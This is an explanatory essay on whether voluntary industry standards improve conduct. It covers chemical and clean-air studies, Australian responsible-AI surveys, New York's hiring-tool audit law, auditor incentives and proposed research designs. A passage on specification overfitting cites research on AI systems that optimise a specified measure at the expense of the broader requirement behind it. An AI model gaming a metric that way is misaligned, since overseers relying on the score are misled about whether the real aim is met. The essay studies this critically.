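In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox compared members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care program with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996. They used the toxic emissions reports that 3,606 plants had to file with the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and weighted each chemical by how dangerous it was, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated how much pollution a plant of a given size and type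 would normally produce, and measured how far above or below that each plant was.

Members improved no faster than non-members, and in some models they improved more slowly. The slower rate was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for fixed differences between companies, so the evidence supports "no benefit" better than "harm". The result is still disappointing because members were dirtier than average for their sectors when the scheme began, and dirty companies usually find it easier to improve. Toxic emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period, so a member could have pointed to a real improvement that the scheme had little to do with.

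King and Lenox suggest that some companies joined for protection, because after an accident they could cite their membership to show that they had followed accepted practice and were not negligent. If so, the legal value of a voluntary standard may attract the firms that most need an excuse. A court could prevent this by asking what a firm did as a member, but outsiders rarely had that information.

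Members may have reported their emissions more carefully than other companies, which would have made them look dirtier, and the study's models explained only a small part of why some companies improved more than others. Still, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a federal report that credits the research with a direct role in improving Responsible Care. By 2002 the industry had replaced the old codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

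### ISO 14001 and clean-air law

ISO 14001 is an environmental management-system standard structured much like ISO/IEC 42001. Firms can declare that they comply, but most of the standard's value comes from certification by an outside auditor. Around 2000, initial certification cost from $25,000 to more than $100,000 per plant.

Potoski and Prakash, in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, studied whether certified plants obeyed the law more often. Their sample had 3,709 American plants subject to clean-air rules, 151 of them certified by the end of 2001. They measured the share of months in 2000 and 2001 in which regulators listed each plant as breaking those rules. They controlled for each plant's record in 1995 and 1996, before the standard was final, and for how often inspectors visited.

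They estimated that certification cut the time a plant spent in violation by about 7 percentage points, or 25 days a year. Most of that reduction comes from the statistical model. In the raw figures, certified plants were in violation 11.4% of the time and the others 12.5%, a difference of about four days a year. The 25-day figure depends on their estimate that the plants that sought certificates would otherwise have been in violation much more often than average. The raw figures also need some caution, because the paper gives 11.4% as the average for the whole sample too, which can't be right if the 96% of plants without a certificate averaged 12.5%.

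The most likely reason ISO 14001 did better than Responsible Care is its outside audit. Managers and regulators told Potoski and Prakash that the audit made shirking harder. Another possible reason is that the two studies measured different things. A plant can obey every clean-air rule and still emit a lot, since the rules mostly prescribed equipment and record-keeping rather than limiting emissions.

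Plants were also more likely to seek a certificate if inspectors visited them more often or if their state had stricter rules on hazardous air pollutants. Potoski and Prakash do not claim that the standard would have worked if the law behind it had been weaker. They also found that plants spent more time in violation in states that shielded companies' own environmental audits from use against them. This is a reason for some caution about safe harbours, though states with worse polluters may have been more likely to pass such laws.

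### Inspections work better than threats

Firms that adopt a standard because a regulator threatens them may do only enough to end the threat. Short and Toffel (2010) examined this in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, using records of American industrial plants under the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Some of these plants had committed to police themselves, which under EPA policy meant finding, reporting and fixing their own violations in return for lower penalties.

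Plants were more likely to keep this commitment when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had made it without an explicit threat of sanctions. Plants with a poor history of compliance were significantly less likely to keep it. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace traditional enforcement.

This implies that frequent inspections matter more for voluntary AI standards than a very large maximum penalty. It also suggests that a standard will have the least effect on reckless firms, the ones governments most want to change. Neither finding is certain to apply to AI standards, because nobody randomly assigned plants to heavy or light inspection, and plants that volunteer without a threat may have been better run from the start.

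Enforcement is harder for AI than for air pollution. Inspectors could visit a chemical plant, and its owner had to publish its emissions each year. No similar public record exists for the errors of hiring tools or credit models. King and Lenox warned that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries, because so few publish comparable figures. Clean-air law also specified what equipment a plant needed, while AI standards mostly let a firm set its own limits. And a supplier can update a model overnight, so the findings of last month's inspection may not apply to the current version.

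### What Australian firms report

The most detailed figures on Australian practice come from Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Index 2025*, which the National AI Centre sponsored. The research firm surveyed 418 people through an online business panel in April and May 2025. All helped decide AI strategy at organisations with at least 20 employees that were using or introducing AI. The 15-minute questionnaire covered 45 practices, which Fifth Quadrant matched to the ten guardrails of the 2024 standard.

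The average score was 43 out of 100, one point lower than in 2024. There is therefore no sign of a quick improvement after the government published its standard, which it did between the two surveys. This is a weak test, however, because the list of practices had grown and many of the firms were new to AI. The scoring is also generous. A firm got two points for each practice it had adopted and one for each it planned to adopt, so a firm that had adopted none of the practices but planned to adopt them all would have scored 50, which is above the average.

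Among the lowest-scoring firms, 81% told Fifth Quadrant they had AI standards or guidelines in place. These firms had adopted an average of only four or five of the 45 practices, which looks a lot like symbolic compliance. About a third of all respondents reported having ISO's AI management-system standard in place. Very few can have meant that they were certified, since so few organisations worldwide are.

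Firms were also more confident than their practices justified. In Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Index 2025 Executive Summary* (2025), the widest gap is for human oversight. While 58% rated their organisation highly on human control, only 23% had adopted specific oversight measures. This somewhat overstates the gap, because those measures were for self-learning or autonomous systems, which not every firm uses. More firms (37%) let a person intervene in important AI decisions, a more basic practice, and by that measure the gap is 21 points instead of 35. For testing, 54% were highly confident and 34% tested regularly and rigorously.

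The figures that the National AI Centre cites, 78% agreement with ethical statements and 29% adoption, evidently come from the 2024 edition of the Responsible AI Index. Maddocks' *Quick tips and helpful tricks* (2025), a law firm's summary, credits them to the 2025 edition, but the government had already quoted both numbers when it launched the voluntary standard in September 2024, seven months before the 2025 survey began. The 2024 edition had a similar sample of 413, according to Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Index 2024* (2024). Its respondents had adopted 12 of 38 practices on average, or about 32%. The 2025 average was also about 32%, so correcting the date makes little difference to the overall picture.

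These surveys can also help to test the prediction that firms will neglect whatever existing law doesn't reach. Averaging Fifth Quadrant's figures for the practices under each guardrail, grouped by how far general law reaches them, gives this result:

| Reach of general law | Guardrails | Number of practices | Average share of firms that had adopted each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before harm | 1, 2, 3, 6 | 18 | 32% |
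| Only after harm | 4, 5, 8 | 12 | 30% |
| Not at all | 7, 9, 10 | 15 | 34% |

The surveyed firms did not favour practices with legal backing. The most common practice, at 49%, was documenting how they developed their AI systems, which no general law requires. This is some evidence that penalties don't decide where firms put their effort. But firms may keep these records because engineers need them, and differences of a few percentage points mean little in a survey of this size. Many respondents may also not have known which practices had legal backing in early 2025, so penalties could matter more as regulators bring cases.

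The pattern was somewhat different in a later group of nearly 250 organisations that assessed themselves with an online version of the index. Fifth Quadrant's *Most Australian AI has no safety net* reports that 53% had engaged their leaders on responsible AI and 45% had a risk or governance committee. Only 20% had robust processes to detect problems such as a model becoming less accurate after release, and 21% had a way to help members of the public harmed by a system. These firms chose to take part, so they may be keener on responsible AI than most. The gap may be a matter of timing, since another 34% planned to start monitoring for loss of accuracy and a committee is a sensible first step. If the same firms still have only a committee in two years, symbolic compliance will be the better explanation.

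### What regulators and researchers found when they looked

Surveys depend on what managers choose to report, but ASIC, the financial regulator, could demand documents for its review *Beware the gap* (2024). The review covered 23 banks, lenders, insurers and financial advice firms, which together were using or developing AI in 624 ways as of December 2023. Nearly half of the firms had no policy that considered fairness or bias towards consumers, and even more had none on telling customers about AI.

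These firms already had a legal duty to treat customers fairly, but many had not worked out what that duty meant for AI. This may be because more than half of their AI uses were less than two years old or still in development, and governance had not caught up. ASIC mainly reviewed policies and procedures, so its findings do not show whether the firms without a fairness policy treated customers worse.

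Sixteen AI companies, including the largest developers, also signed voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023 and 2024, such as testing their models and protecting them from theft. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored each company's public record against these commitments. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, but the average was 53%. On protecting the files that contain a trained model, the average was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero.

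A zero there means a company had published no evidence of security, not that it had none. Companies have good reasons to keep their defences secret, so the low score mostly shows how little an outsider can verify. The high scores have a similar weakness, since companies earn them by publishing documents.

### New York's audits of hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 is the closest thing to a test of what happens when a legislature makes part of a voluntary standard compulsory. Since July 2023, the city has been able to fine employers up to $1,500 per violation for skipping the required bias audit of a hiring tool, not publishing a summary of the results, or not notifying applicants.

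In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues report that 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for these documents and found 18 audit summaries and 13 notices to applicants. These counts can't be turned into a rate of lawbreaking, because the law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An employer that posted neither document might be breaking the law, might use no such tool, or might have concluded that its recruiters still make the real decisions.

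The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible department had received two complaints about hiring tools in about two years. When auditors rang the city's helpline to make test complaints, three-quarters of the calls never reached the department. The department had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

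This law was binding and carried fines, so its weak results can't be explained by compliance being voluntary. The city relied on complaints from applicants, who often cannot tell that software rejected them. This fits the evidence that plants kept their commitments under the Clean Air Act when regulators watched them closely.

### How much a certificate proves

In ISO schemes, the firm that wants a certificate chooses and pays the auditor. An auditor who fails too many clients may lose them to a more lenient competitor. Accreditation is supposed to counter this, but accreditation bodies check only some of an auditor's work.

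Auditors also look at samples. If a company runs 40 AI systems and has never tested four of them, an auditor who picks five at random has about a 57% chance of missing all four. If auditors draw a fresh random sample in each of the next two years, the chance of missing all four in all three years is about 19%. But if the company suggests which systems to look at, it could keep auditors from ever examining the untested ones.

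*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that shows how much the way auditors are paid can matter. Industrial plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors routinely reported readings just below the legal limit when the true ones were higher. For about half of 473 plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Later they also paid auditors for accuracy. False reports of compliance fell by about 80%, and the plants cut their pollution.

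The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which change mattered most. It does show that more honest audits can change what a plant does as well as what its auditor reports. No AI certification scheme appears to work this way, but one could if firms paid into a common fund and an accreditation body assigned the auditors.

Christmann and Taylor (2005), in *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards*, found that ISO-certified firms in China chose how fully to comply with the standard partly according to how closely customers monitored them and what sanctions they expected. A hospital that asks a certified supplier for test results may therefore get better compliance than one that only files the certificate.

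Some certificates are known to have rested on very poor checks. In August 2012 the Italian certifier RINA certified a garment factory in Karachi under SA8000, a labour standard that covers workplace safety. RINA relied on a local partner's inspection. About three weeks later a fire killed more than 250 people there, many of them trapped behind barred windows and locked exits.

The German certifier TÜV Rheinland approved the quality system of Poly Implant Prothèse, a French maker of breast implants. The company was filling many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone. It knew when inspections were coming and hid the evidence beforehand. TÜV Rheinland had checked the company's system and documents but did not test the implants. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor could make the same mistake if it confirmed that a company has a procedure for testing its models but did not test any of them.

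### Improving a number without achieving its aim

One response to empty paperwork is to require a measurement, but a firm can improve its score without achieving what the score is meant to track. In *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence*, Roth, Luz de Araujo and colleagues (2024) use the term "specification overfitting" for cases where an AI system focuses too much on a specified measure, at the expense of the broader requirement behind it or of task performance.

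New York's hiring law, for example, requires the auditor of a tool that selects candidates to report an "impact ratio", the share of one group that the tool selects divided by the share of the group it selects most often. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 equally qualified women apply for jobs, and the tool shortlists 100 of the men and 60 of the women. The women's impact ratio is 6% divided by 10%, or 0.6. American agencies have traditionally treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination.

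The employer then adds 30 more women at the bottom of the shortlist, which raises the ratio to 0.9. Recruiters read from the top and stop after 50 names, which are still 40 men and 10 women. The published ratio has improved by half, but no additional women have got interviews. The employer might believe it has fixed the problem.

An auditor could catch this by also measuring who gets interviews. But a developer can meet each extra measure in an unhelpful way too, and improving one can make another worse. The law's audits cover sex, race and ethnicity but not age or disability, so a developer could raise the ratios it has to publish while treating older applicants less fairly. Roth and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act rests on two doubtful assumptions: that some measure can accurately capture each requirement, and that changing a system to meet it won't harm the system in other ways.

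Researchers have given developers little help with this. Roth and colleagues reviewed 74 papers that measured some additional property of an AI system, such as fairness or robustness. In 62 of them the researchers tried to improve the measure, and in 48 they checked how this affected other measures. But 59 gave no advice on how to use such a measure while building a system.

This problem predates AI. King and Lenox note that under Responsible Care, a chemical company could satisfy the rule on reducing waste by using less paper in its offices. Vague standards allow this kind of evasion. Precise standards can be evaded in a different way, as in the hiring example, but they at least give an outsider something to check. Those checks work best when the firm cannot predict all of them.

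### The comparison that nobody has made

No published study appears to have compared safety outcomes at firms subject to one of the four legal routes with outcomes at similar firms that aren't. The surveys counted practices, the New York researchers counted documents, and ASIC examined policies, but none measured whether fewer people suffered wrongful rejections, missed diagnoses or leaks of personal data.

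Researchers could test whether legal pressure changes what firms do by comparing firms just above the Privacy Act's turnover threshold of A$3 million with those just below it, since the two groups should be otherwise similar. They would have to exclude small businesses that the Act covers anyway, such as health providers, and watch for firms that keep their turnover low to avoid the Act.

Serious failures may be too rare for researchers to measure reliably whether legal pressure reduces them. If 2% of firms had a serious AI incident each year and legal pressure cut that to 1%, a study would need roughly 2,300 firms in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. The 2025 index surveyed 418 firms in total. Researchers could follow firms for longer or count smaller failures, such as errors that customers successfully challenge.

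To learn whether legal pressure reduces AI incidents, researchers would need a way to find the incidents. Firms under legal pressure may monitor their systems more closely and report more of what goes wrong, which would make them look less safe than firms that never check. Testing the systems directly would be better, for instance by sending employers matched job applications that differ only in the applicant's sex or age. A regulator could choose at random which employers to inspect, then send the applications to inspected and uninspected employers a year later and compare how the two groups' hiring tools treated the applicants.
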